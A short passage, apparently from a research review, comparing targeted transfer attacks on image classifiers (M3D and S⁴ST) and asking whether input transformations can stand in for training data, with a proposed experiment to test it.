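Within a single method, however, more data can help a lot. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* trained M3D on different numbers of images and found almost no targeted transfer when there were too few. It compares this with an iterative attack without input transformations, which also almost never transfers. It argues that resized or rearranged copies of one photograph bring out objects and textures that the surrogate normally ignores, and so partly replace thousands of other photographs. The similar success rates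 are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show that the two attacks learn the same thing. Training M3D on a few hundred photographs with S⁴ST's transformations would test more directly whether transformations can replace data.
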